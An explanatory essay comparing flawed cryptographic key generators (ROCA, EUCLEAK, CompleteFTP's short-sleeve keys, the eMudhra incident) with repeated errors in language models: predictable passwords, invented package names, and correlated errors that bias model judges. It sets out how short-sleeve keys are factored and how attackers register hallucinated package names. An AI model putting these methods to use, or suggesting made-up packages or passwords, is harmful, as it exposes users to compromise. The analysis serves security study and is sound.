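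Certified components can also be used in a process that the certificate doesn't cover. According to Business Today's *eMudhra shares plunge 14%, take three day fall to 34%; here's why*, eMudhra generated its keys in hardware modules certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, but its own script then damaged the keys. *DROIDCCT* describes a similar problem on phones, where software can misuse the output of a certified generator.

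Another flaw in Infineon's code went unnoticed even longer than ROCA. In 2024, the French security company NinjaLab reported a timing leak in Infineon's elliptic-curve library. Every ECDSA signature requires calculating k^-1, and the time the library took to do this depended on secret numbers. The library used a version of Euclid's algorithm, which needs more steps for some numbers than for others. By measuring the chip's electromagnetic radiation while it signed, an attacker could work out k and then the private key. NinjaLab called the attack EUCLEAK and said the flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

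EUCLEAK is much less dangerous than ROCA, because the attacker needs physical access to the device and laboratory equipment. The keys are strong, and nobody can calculate them from the public keys. But resistance to this kind of measurement is one of the main things smart card evaluators look for, so the number of evaluations that missed the flaw is more troubling than the attack.

### Short-sleeve keys

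Researchers have found many of the flaws by collecting public keys and looking for patterns. Hanno Böck's badkeys project makes this work easier to repeat. Its software tests a key for known problems such as the Debian flaw, ROCA and close primes, and compares it with lists of private keys that people have published by mistake. While developing it, Böck collected a very large number of keys from certificate logs, Internet scans and PGP.

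In this collection, researchers found the RSA moduli with regularly spaced blocks of zeros. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* describes two such patterns, one of which the company traced to old versions of CompleteFTP.

Programs store very long numbers as rows of smaller units called limbs. CompleteFTP used 32-bit limbs, but its random number function requested only one random byte (8 bits) for each limb and left the other 24 bits as zeros. A 1024-bit prime has 32 limbs, so it contained at most 256 random bits.

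That is still far too many to guess, but the regular gaps make the modulus easy to factor. The primes 2003 and 5003 show why. Divided into groups of three digits, they are 2|003 and 5|003, and each group contains a small number. If x stands for 1000, they can be written as 2x + 3 and 5x + 3. Their product is 10,021,009, and its groups give the polynomial

10x² + 21x + 9 = (2x + 3)(5x + 3).

An attacker who sees only 10,021,009 can read off the polynomial on the left, factor it with school algebra and set x = 1000 to get both primes. Even very long polynomials are easy to factor, unlike large whole numbers.

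With ordinary primes, the groups overflow into one another during multiplication. For example, 2789 × 5683 = 15,849,887, which gives the polynomial 15x² + 849x + 887. It has no such factors, so the method fails.

The attack on CompleteFTP's keys needed one more step because the function also set the highest bit of each number, which made the top limb very large. Doubling a prime moves this bit into the next limb, where it counts as 1, so all the limbs are small again. The attacker doesn't know the primes, but can multiply the modulus by four to get the product of the doubled primes.

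DSA keys from the same function were even easier to break. A 160-bit private key has five limbs, each with only one random byte, which could not be zero, so there were only 255^5 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million guesses per second, trying all of them takes about 12 days.

The researchers recovered 603 RSA and 74 DSA private keys from CompleteFTP. They also broke 26 RSA keys with the other pattern, whose origin they could not determine. Some of these were in expired certificates issued to large organisations, including Yahoo and Verizon, and others were on devices with NetApp software. Trail of Bits warns that the counts do not show how common the flaw is, because the data contain mostly RSA keys for SSH.

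Old Internet scans also showed that the number of servers with weak CompleteFTP keys grew from December 2016 until March 2019, then stopped growing as soon as a new version began to generate RSA keys with Microsoft's standard library. Since then, fewer and fewer servers have run an affected version, but the share with weak keys has levelled off, apparently because customers install updates but keep their old keys. New versions continued to generate weak DSA keys until December 2023.

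### Phones and developers' accounts

Internet scans can't find the keys that phones generate but don't publish, so *DROIDCCT* had phones create new ones for the test. The researchers found 94 weak keys among 505 million RSA keys. Eight came from a Marvell chip that produced or stored corrupted keys, which did not work at all. The other 86 came from phones with Google's Tensor chip and outdated firmware, and had primes consisting mostly of zeros, much like short-sleeve keys.

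Google had already fixed that flaw in 2022. The affected implementation was a StrongBox, a separate security processor that was Common Criteria certified, according to the study. Such keys were reassuringly rare in the study, but the number of affected phones may be higher, because each phone created only a few keys and some manufacturers' devices are much more common than others.

The study also found a weakness that resembles EUCLEAK. On 3,159 of 131,755 devices, signing time appeared to depend on the length of k. One phone signed about two milliseconds faster when k was at least eight bits shorter than usual. The researchers regard this as a first screening because measurements on a busy phone are imprecise.

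Internet scans also cannot collect the keys people use to log in to servers, but platforms for software developers publish them. For *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (2025), Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues twice downloaded the public SSH keys of GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad users.

| | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct keys | 14.6 million | 17.1 million |
| RSA keys with the Debian flaw | 129 | 113 |
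| Keys with the ROCA flaw | 93 | 25 |
| RSA keys with a shared or small factor | 362 | 149 |
| RSA keys shorter than 830 bits | 93 | 98 |

Weak keys were very rare, but some keys from the Debian flaw were still in people's accounts more than 16 years after it became public. Most of the weak keys on the researchers' blocklists that were found in both years were on Launchpad, which is used mainly by Ubuntu developers. The number of ROCA keys on GitLab fell sharply, probably because the researchers had reported them.

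The keys with small factors were weak for a different reason. In 2023, 56 of the keys were well formed and shared a prime with another key, but in 2025 none did. The rest probably contained a typing or copying error. One wrong character changes the modulus to a different number, which often has small factors. An attacker who factors the altered modulus may be able to log in with such a key, even though its owner can't.

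The study's data can't show how many of these accounts are still active. A weak key in a forgotten account matters little unless the account can still change software that others use.

### eMudhra

In October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne discovered that eight of eMudhra's intermediate authorities had private keys that were numbers below 256. Browsers have a built-in list of root certificates. A root's owner uses it to sign certificates for intermediate authorities, which then sign the certificates of websites. Six of the eight could sign certificates for websites, and two for software.

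Only eMudhra used the script that damaged the keys, so no other organisation had the same fault, but everyone trusted eMudhra. Any trusted authority can vouch for any website, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes*, so an attacker with one of the keys could have impersonated even a bank that had no dealings with eMudhra.

The trouble began on 30 April 2025, at a formal procedure for generating authority keys. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that staff generated 16 keys in one manufacturer's hardware modules and planned to move them to another manufacturer's. To do this, they wrote a script and switched off the first module's FIPS-approved mode. One line of the script kept only the first byte of each elliptic-curve key. The eight results were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, according to Business Today's *What caused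 the eMudhra security key crisis?*

On the small curve that illustrated Estonia's new keys, a private key of 4 means adding up four copies of the starting point, which gives (3, 1). eMudhra used the much larger curve P-384, but anyone could find a private key by counting how many copies of the starting point add up to the public key, because the count was at most 255. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* quotes the researcher Scott Helme, who recovered all the keys on a laptop in less than a second. eMudhra suggested that Wayne might have used AI, but a search this short doesn't require it.

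The sound keys still existed alongside the damaged ones under similar labels, and staff picked the damaged ones when they prepared the certificates. In May 2025, Sectigo, another authority, also signed all eight certificates, so software that relied on Sectigo trusted them too.

Later that month, the signatures on six of eMudhra's lists of revoked certificates did not match the public keys in its certificates. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the public record of the incident, shows that Sectigo's first warning was quarantined as suspected spam. After a second warning, eMudhra concluded that it had signed the lists with the wrong keys. It signed them again and promised to check future signatures automatically. The case was closed in July 2025.

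The first signatures probably came from the sound keys. In NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight*, Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation says that eMudhra used the weak keys for the new signatures. Nobody seems to have asked why there were two sets of keys. If he is right, the company removed the only visible evidence of the mistake, and its new checks would have approved every later signature.

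The weak keys also passed two annual audits under WebTrust, the scheme certificate authorities use to show browser makers that they follow the rules. eMudhra noted in its incident report that these rules did not require it to test the strength of its own keys.

Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys on 17 October 2026, the day Wayne reported them, and eMudhra revoked the certificates the next day. Mozilla and Google also stopped trusting the root that had signed those certificates. eMudhra estimated that this forced customers to replace about 30,000 certificates, although none of them had been signed with the weak keys. On 22 October, eMudhra's board decided to leave the global market for web certificates.

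eMudhra first said the eight RSA keys from the same procedure were safe. It withdrew this assurance in November, after finding that their secret parts had been in an ordinary computer's memory during the transfer. *eMudhra security incident* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that the company also revoked these keys on 7 November because it could not establish that staff had followed its own rules.

The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) says eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the problem was limited to the known keys. Google therefore decided to stop trusting new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root too. According to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), Chrome and Mozilla set the cut-off at 16 November, and Microsoft planned to remove the root from its Edge browser the same day. eMudhra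 said Apple would end its trust on 30 November.

There is no confirmed misuse. The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra’s digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (2026) reports that Google found no website certificates from the six authorities in the public logs. This is good evidence that no one attacked browsers that reject unlogged certificates, but many other programs accept them, and an attack on those programs would not have appeared in the logs. On Macs, for instance, the command-line tools git and curl trusted the weak authorities until Apple's update of 9 November.

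### Remedies and their limits

A build-time check like the one Coinkite added after the thefts takes little effort and runs on every build, but it catches only mistakes that somebody foresaw. The Coldcard's firmware already had a safeguard of this kind, and it missed the fault. A build-time check would also have missed Infineon's flaw, because the library did use the right generator.

Certification authorities now screen their customers' keys, which works well for known flaws in web certificates. Developer platforms are less strict. When Bäumer and colleagues uploaded deliberately weak keys in January 2025, GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad all accepted an RSA key with the Debian flaw, and only GitHub rejected a ROCA key. GitLab later planned to warn users about weak RSA keys, while GitHub closed the researchers' report as out of scope. No one screens wallet keys, and screening can't detect undiscovered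 flaws.

Mixing several sources of randomness protects against the failure of one of them, provided that the rest of the code preserves what the others contribute. The later Coldcards collected random data from two additional chips but kept only 32 bits of it. Of the seven cases in the table, only the network devices clearly lacked good randomness to begin with, which is the problem that mixing addresses. In Debian's OpenSSL and eMudhra's script, good random data was available, but faulty code discarded most of it. CompleteFTP used all the random data it requested but requested only a quarter of what it needed.

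Another remedy is to avoid randomness where it isn't needed. A signing program can calculate k from the private key and the message, so a bad generator can't expose the key. PuTTY, a popular SSH program, had done this since 2001, but its method produced numbers of at most 512 bits, which was enough for DSA. When PuTTY's developers later added the elliptic curve P-521, which needs values of up to 521 bits, the first nine bits of k were always zero. Bäumer and colleagues showed that 60 signatures were enough to calculate the private key. Normally only the servers a user logs in to receive these signatures, so the main danger was a malicious or compromised server. The developers fixed the flaw in 2024 by adopting a standard method for calculating k.

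Böck recommends well-tested libraries such as OpenSSL over obscure ones, and CompleteFTP's switch to Microsoft's library, which ended its flaw, supports this advice. But a flaw in a widely used library can harm more people, and switching to such a library can introduce new mistakes. The Debian flaw was in a modified copy of OpenSSL, and the Coldcard flaw arose while Coinkite was moving to a better-tested library.

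None of these measures repairs keys that already exist. CompleteFTP's May 2026 update therefore checks the keys on the server where it is installed and alerts the owner if one is weak. The alert reaches customers who install updates but never replace their keys, though they still have to generate a new key pair and give the public key to everyone who connects.

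## Repeated errors in language models used by many people

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are also shared components. A few companies supply them to millions of people, so a model's repeated mistake can reach many unrelated users. Asking a model for a password is the closest parallel to using a faulty key generator. Models also make up names of software packages, and different models often give the same wrong answer to a test question.

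### How a model chooses its next word

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. At each step, it uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one token according to these probabilities. Training makes the model assign much higher probabilities to likely continuations of a text than to unlikely ones. A password generator, however, needs to give every permitted character an equal chance.

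A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less even. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose the first character of a password is v with a probability of 60%, k with 30% and G with 10%. At T = 0.5, the probability of v rises to 78%. At T = 2, it falls to 47%, still well above the 33% of an even draw. Even if the random numbers used in the draw are excellent, as they were in Infineon's chips, the draw mostly selects the same few characters.

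### Passwords from three models

In *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026), the AI security company Irregular sent the request "Please generate a password" to each of three models 50 times, always in a new conversation and at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Different passwords out of 50 | Most frequent password | Common opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 times | `G7$kL9#m` (26 passwords) |
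| GPT-5.2 | 49 | twice | `vQ7!mZ2` (20 passwords) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | once | `kP9` (15 passwords) |

Irregular reported the repeated passwords for Claude, and the other figures come from counting the passwords in Irregular's lists. GPT-5.2 often suggested several passwords at once, so its row covers only the first password in each reply.

Claude was the only one of the three models that often repeated whole passwords. Two strangers who asked it for a password could easily have received the same one, much as Finnie's servers ended up with the same SSH key. The other two models' passwords were nearly all different but followed narrow patterns.

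A random 16-character password drawn from 70 letters, digits and symbols has about 98 bits of entropy, or 6.13 per character. To estimate the entropy of Claude's passwords, Irregular counted how often each character appeared in each position. More than half of the passwords began with G, for example, so the first character contributed only about 2.08 bits. The total across all positions was about 27 bits. At a million guesses per second, an attacker would need about two minutes to try 2^27 passwords.

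GPT-5.2 gives users limited access to its probabilities, so Irregular could use them to estimate the entropy instead. One 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy rather than more than 120. Its fifteenth character, the digit 2, had a probability of 99.7%.

Both estimates are rough. The first uses only 50 passwords and adds up the entropy of each position as if the positions were independent, although the characters are clearly correlated. The second comes from a single reply. For Claude, the average is also less informative than min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely value. If the most frequent password has a probability of 36%, as in the sample, the min-entropy is only about 1.5 bits, and an attacker's first guess would be right for more than a third of the passwords users got from this model with this request.

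Password-strength meters did not detect any of this. The popular password manager KeePass rated one of Claude's passwords at about 100 bits, and the strength estimator zxcvbn calculated that cracking it would take "centuries". Such meters base their scores on length, the kinds of characters, common formats and dictionary words, so Claude's passwords score well because they are long and varied and contain no words. A meter also examines only one password at a time, so it cannot detect that the model has given the same password to other people.

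Raising the temperature did not help much. The most frequent password appeared in all ten attempts at temperature zero and still appeared in two of ten at 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows.

Other reports describe similar findings in less detail. NDTV described another Irregular test in February 2026, in which Claude generated only 23 different passwords in 50 attempts and repeated one of them ten times. NDTV also reported that Sky News had verified the findings. *LLM-generated passwords are indefensible. Your codebase may already prove it* (April 2026), a CSO Online column, says that separate research by the security company Kaspersky reached the same conclusion. The column extends this conclusion to every leading model, but Irregular's three lists can't support a claim that broad.

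### Password generation by coding agents

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, can call a secure generator with a single line instead of making up a password themselves. Irregular found that they did so inconsistently. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 usually made up the password, while the newer Opus 4.6 usually ran a secure command. But Opus 4.6 made up the password when asked to "suggest" one instead of "generate" one. Google's coding agent showed the same difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex used a secure generator only some of the time.

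The risk is greater when the user never mentions passwords. Some agents created a secure password when asked to set up "a secure MariaDB server" (a database server), but could make up a password themselves when the request left out the word "secure". The user might not know that the finished program contained a password.

A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) calls this "a fixable problem", since a model could learn to use the operating system's random numbers. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 supports this view. Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer who writes the blog, still considers the weakness a problem because autonomous AI agents will be creating accounts. Both can be right, because a secure command removes the flaw only if the agent runs it every time. These results are for models available in February 2026, and later ones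 may do better.

Irregular also searched GitHub for fragments typical of Claude's and Gemini's passwords and found dozens of matches, including in test code and setup instructions. It describes how an attacker could try such passwords first but reports no case in which anyone did, whereas the wallet flaws led to thefts. It calculates cracking times for an attacker who has a stolen password hash and can test guesses quickly. A login page that blocks users after a few failed attempts would prevent a search of 2^27 passwords, but an attacker could still guess correctly within those attempts.

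### Invented software packages

Programmers usually install packages of existing code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, using a command that includes the package's name. Language models that write code often supply these names, and some refer to packages that do not exist. Researchers call this package hallucination.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in the two languages. Half of the requests were based on questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from installation commands in the output and asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They compared these names with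 lists from the two registries.

Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. Many were repeats, leaving 205,474 distinct invented names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2% invented names, and the 13 open models averaged 21.7%. Only about 7% of the output contained installation commands, so most of the names came from the follow-up questions. A programmer whose code fails because of a missing package might ask the same questions, but one who never asks them would see fewer invented names.

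Whether a model repeats an invented name matters most to an attacker. Using four of the models and only Python, the researchers repeated, ten times each, 500 requests that had led to an invented name. In 43% of cases the name appeared in all ten repeats, and in 39% it never appeared again. Many of the invented names were therefore stable errors that other users asking the same question would probably also have received. Always choosing the most likely token would not remove these errors, because the invented name can be the most likely continuation.

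### How an attacker can use a recurring name

An attacker asks a model many programming questions and notes which suggested packages do not exist. The attacker then uploads malicious code to the registry under one of these names. When the model later suggests that package to someone else, installing it runs the attacker's code. The attacker never has to contact the victim or tamper with the model. Checking that the package exists gives no protection, because the attacker has already created it.

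Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that anyone with an email address can upload packages and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. He estimates that a search for invented names on the scale of his study would cost about $1,160. There is some evidence that people would install such packages. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a researcher named Lanyado published a package under an invented name. People downloaded it, and other software came to depend on it.

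### Later tests of package names

Churilov repeated the study in April 2026 with five newer models, giving each nearly 40,000 of the original requests. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names did not exist. In his test, the open model from DeepSeek was no worse than the commercial ones. Smaller models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (August 2026) tested eight models, several of them small, and found an average rate of 24.7% for Python. Its best defence was retrieval, which looks up relevant information and adds it to the request, and this cut the rate to 11.5%.

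| Study | Models | Package names that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues, 2024 | 3 commercial | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues, 2024 | 13 open | 21.7% |
| Churilov, April 2026 | 5 leading models | 3.6–5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, August 2026 | 8, several of them small (Python only) | 24.7%, or 11.5% with retrieval |

The studies extracted and checked names differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. Churilov lowered his rates by about a fifth in November 2026, partly because he had counted some correct code as wrong. Python code can be correct even when it refers to a package by a name that differs from the one in the registry.

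Churilov found that all five models invented 104 of the same package names. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for about 42% of all the times a model suggested a nonexistent package. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of models from four companies. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often refer to packages by informal names, or that they extend common naming patterns too far.

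Two other results suggest that shared names matter less. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the invented package names in their study were each produced by only one model. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used real users' requests and concluded that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes rather than inventing the same package. But it found only 47 invented names for Python, and a small set of varied requests gives a name few chances to recur. Churilov's larger sample is better suited to finding shared names, though most invented names are still not shared by every model.

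Churilov also checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. His list of names that all five models had invented was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November 2026, so he could compare published and unpublished names. About 1% of each group, 25 names in total, appeared in a registry during that time. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were so small that only a large increase would have been detectable.

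One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others and warns that researchers and defenders also reserve names. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had already removed. This kind of attack is therefore clearly possible, but Churilov does not show that whoever uploaded the malware under an invented name got that name from a model, or that a model's suggestion led anyone to install the package.

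### Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

A second model can guard against the first one's errors, but only if the two fail on different questions or at least give different wrong answers. Two studies from 2025 measured this with multiple-choice tests, using different methods. To illustrate the difference, suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12, and on 8 of those 12 they choose the same wrong answer.

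*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models got wrong. In the example, there are 12 such questions, and the models chose the same wrong answer on 8 of them, or 67%. Each question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree 33% of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead compared agreement on all the questions with what two independent models of the same accuracy would achieve. Their measure, called CAPA, is

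(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the example, the models give the same answer to 80 questions, the 72 that both got right and the 8 shared mistakes. Two independent models would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and they would choose the same wrong answer on a third of that 4%. Chance agreement is therefore about 65.3%, and the result is

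(0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42.

Zero means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. CAPA also accounts for how often the two models fail together. They both fail on 12 questions, while independent models would both fail on only 4. Kim and colleagues' measure depends only on which wrong answers the models choose. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options, so two models that pick different answers by narrow margins still count as similar.

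### How often different models agree on a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public collections of test results:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Chance agreement is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Almost every pair of models exceeded it in both collections.

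Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between these two models. A customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing, much like someone using two wallet apps with the same random function.

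Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

The chance baselines are probably too low. Test writers include plausible wrong answers, and even two people who studied separately would choose the same ones more often than random guessing predicts. Mistakes in the official answers also inflate the measured overlap, because two models that both give the correct answer are then counted as sharing an error. This could matter more for accurate models, which make fewer real errors. The results are therefore good evidence that models' errors overlap, but they do not show how much of the overlap comes from shared training data or design.

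### Models that judge other models

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers because human grading is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues show that shared errors distort these grades. The judge model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one, and it can mark a better model's correct answer as wrong if it would have answered incorrectly. Judges in their tests therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

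Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions. The judges could not see the official answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, and this relationship weakened but remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge from another company may therefore still be biased if the two models make similar mistakes.

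These are correlations. Goel and colleagues note that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Multiple-choice tests also differ from everyday use, in which models write free text.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that use language models to choose applicants. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some agreement between the models is reasonable, because some applicants are unsuitable for the job. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rate as unsuitable gains little by applying to another employer. The simulation does not establish that real applicants have lost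 jobs in this way.

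## How far a flawed key library resembles a flawed shared model

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied its effects on hiring and lending in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants, and they note that the comparison is also common in computer security. Their claims don't extend to a detailed comparison between key generators and language models, so that comparison is an inference from the documented cases of each.

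### How sharing changes the number of failures

Suppose 1,000 organisations need a component and any such component has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Average number of organisations affected | Chance that none is affected | Chance that all 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate components | 10 | about 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 10^2000 |
| 10 components with 100 users each | 10 | 90.4% | 1 in 10^20 |
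| 1 shared component | 10 | 99% | 1% |

The average and each organisation's own risk are the same in every row. The difference between the rows matters to whoever has to deal with all the failures at once, as Estonia did when its update system could not handle so many cards.

The example assumes that a shared component is as likely to be flawed as a private one, but a popular library often gets more testing. If the extra testing lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.1%, the average number of failures falls from 10 to 1, but the worst case is still 1,000. For a language model, the 1,000 users would be those who make the same kind of request, because even a flawed model answers many other requests correctly.

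Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing can also change the average if the users compete. In their model, two firms hire in random order, each taking one applicant from the same pool. Each firm can use its own reviewer or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own reviewer ranks them correctly 60% of the time and in random order otherwise. The algorithm ranks them correctly 63% of the time.

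| | Average value of first hire | Average value of second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewers | 8.00 | 5.20 | 13.20 |
| Shared algorithm | 8.15 | 5.00 | 13.15 |

The algorithm improves the first firm's hire. But if it ranks the best applicant too low, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, whereas a separate reviewer might have spotted that applicant. Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up with slightly worse hires in total than if both had used separate reviewers.

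With most key flaws, including Debian's, one owner's weak key does not weaken anyone else's. Shared primes are the exception, because two keys that have a prime in common expose each other.

The loss in hiring may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. Individual applicants can still fare very differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Peng and Garg in which monoculture helps applicants find suitable jobs but makes outcomes more variable for those at high risk.

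*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how much different systems' failures fall on the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers' systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independent errors would shut 0.1% of applicants out of all three jobs. If 2% are actually shut out, the ratio is 20.

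Researchers trained simple models on census and credit records to make related predictions, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people than models trained on separate records from the same source, although both sets of models had nearly identical error rates. An auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference, and one who compared racial groups would have missed most of it, because the effect was much stronger for individuals than for groups.

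A shared starting model had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues used a small photo collection to adapt CLIP, an existing image model, to recognise earrings and necklaces. To their surprise, the failures of models built on CLIP overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning quirks of the small collection. A common component is therefore a reason to test for shared failures, but does not prove they exist.

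### What a collection of outputs can reveal

Anyone can collect public keys, but most of a language model's answers stay private. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log the answers, subject to its privacy commitments, but each user sees only their own. If an organisation downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer doesn't see the answers.

Outsiders can collect a model's answers by asking it the same questions many times, as Irregular did with passwords. This resembles generating keys on a purchased smart card. It doesn't show what the model's users asked or what they did with the answers. Studying decisions about people would also require records of how several organisations treated the same person. Bommasani and colleagues note that such data are often missing, for example because of privacy concerns.

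Even a complete collection of a model's answers would be harder to interpret than a collection of keys. A prime shared by two users' keys proves a fault, but two users who get the same answer from a model may both have the right one. Passwords are an exception, because a model should never give two strangers the same one. For most other questions, repetition shows only that an answer is stable, and somebody still has to check whether it is wrong.

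### One discovery and many users

An attacker can use a package name that a model often invents against many users, just as they can use a list of weak Debian keys. However, an attacker who registers the name has to wait for someone to ask a question that leads the model to suggest it, whereas an attacker with access to public keys can choose a victim and check in advance whether their key is weak. Defenders can also use a single discovery to protect everyone. Browser makers blocked eMudhra's keys for all their users, and a package registry can reserve an invented name before anyone abuses it.

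A guessable key causes no damage until somebody guesses it, so there can still be time to fix the flaw. Many model errors, however, do harm without an attacker. For example, an applicant whom a model wrongly rejects loses the interview immediately, even if nobody ever discovers the error.

### What remains after the supplier's repair

Replacing a faulty library left the keys it had generated in use, and replacing a model likewise leaves its earlier outputs in use. Some kinds of output are easier to find and correct than others.

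| Output | Finding it later | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak key | Test the public key, if a list or fingerprint exists | Generate a new key and replace the old one everywhere |
| Program code | Search for known mistakes, since code seldom shows which model wrote it | Change the code and update every copy |
| Decision about a person | Check the organisation's records, if they name the model and version | Decide again, if the job or loan is still available |
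| Text | Often impossible once people have copied and edited it | Publish a correction, which may not reach every reader |

Weak keys are easier to find than a model's flawed code or text, yet some weak Debian keys were still in use 16 years later. Code and text also lack the expiry dates that prompt website owners to renew certificates. But people read many of a model's answers once and never use them again, while a key protects something for as long as it is in use. The closest parallel is therefore model-written code that keeps running, especially if it contains a password or installs packages.

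### Where the comparison breaks down

Calculating a private key from its public key proves that the key is weak. Many model outputs have no comparable test. Kim and colleagues, for instance, had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. They compared the results with their own ratings of 450 pairs, and acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. If experts disagree about the right answer, even the supplier cannot say how many of a model's outputs are faulty.

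A faulty library also makes the same mistake every time, so a version number or production date may be enough to identify the affected owners. A model, by contrast, can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, though rewording may change its errors less than this suggests. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems under three kinds of instructions. Programs written under different instructions failed the same tests almost as often as programs written under the same instructions.

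A flawed model can also be easier to repair than a flawed key library, because a company that hosts a model can replace it for all users at once, without persuading thousands of administrators to act. But the same update can give every user a new fault. If each update had a 1% chance of introducing one, the chance of at least one in 12 monthly updates would be about 11%. Releasing an update to a few users first limits the damage only if the fault shows quickly, and a fault that produces weak keys would not. Downloaded models are more like libraries, because old copies stay in use until their owners replace them.

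Users can also catch some model errors. A programmer usually notices when a package the model invented fails to install, while a weak key works normally. Shared model errors are therefore most like weak keys when the output looks plausible and nobody checks it.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

Spreading users over several suppliers limits how many keys fail together but does not lower the average number of failures. Failures become rarer only if each user combines components so that one can fail without harm, as in a multisignature wallet with keys from different makes of device. An extra component can also increase the risk. If a server accepts either of two login keys and each has an independent 1% chance of being weak, the chance that an attacker can get in is about 2%.

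Adding a second reviewer is another way to combine components. Suppose two reviewers, human or AI, each miss 10% of the faults in a program. The share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. This correlation is 0 if the reviewers miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones.

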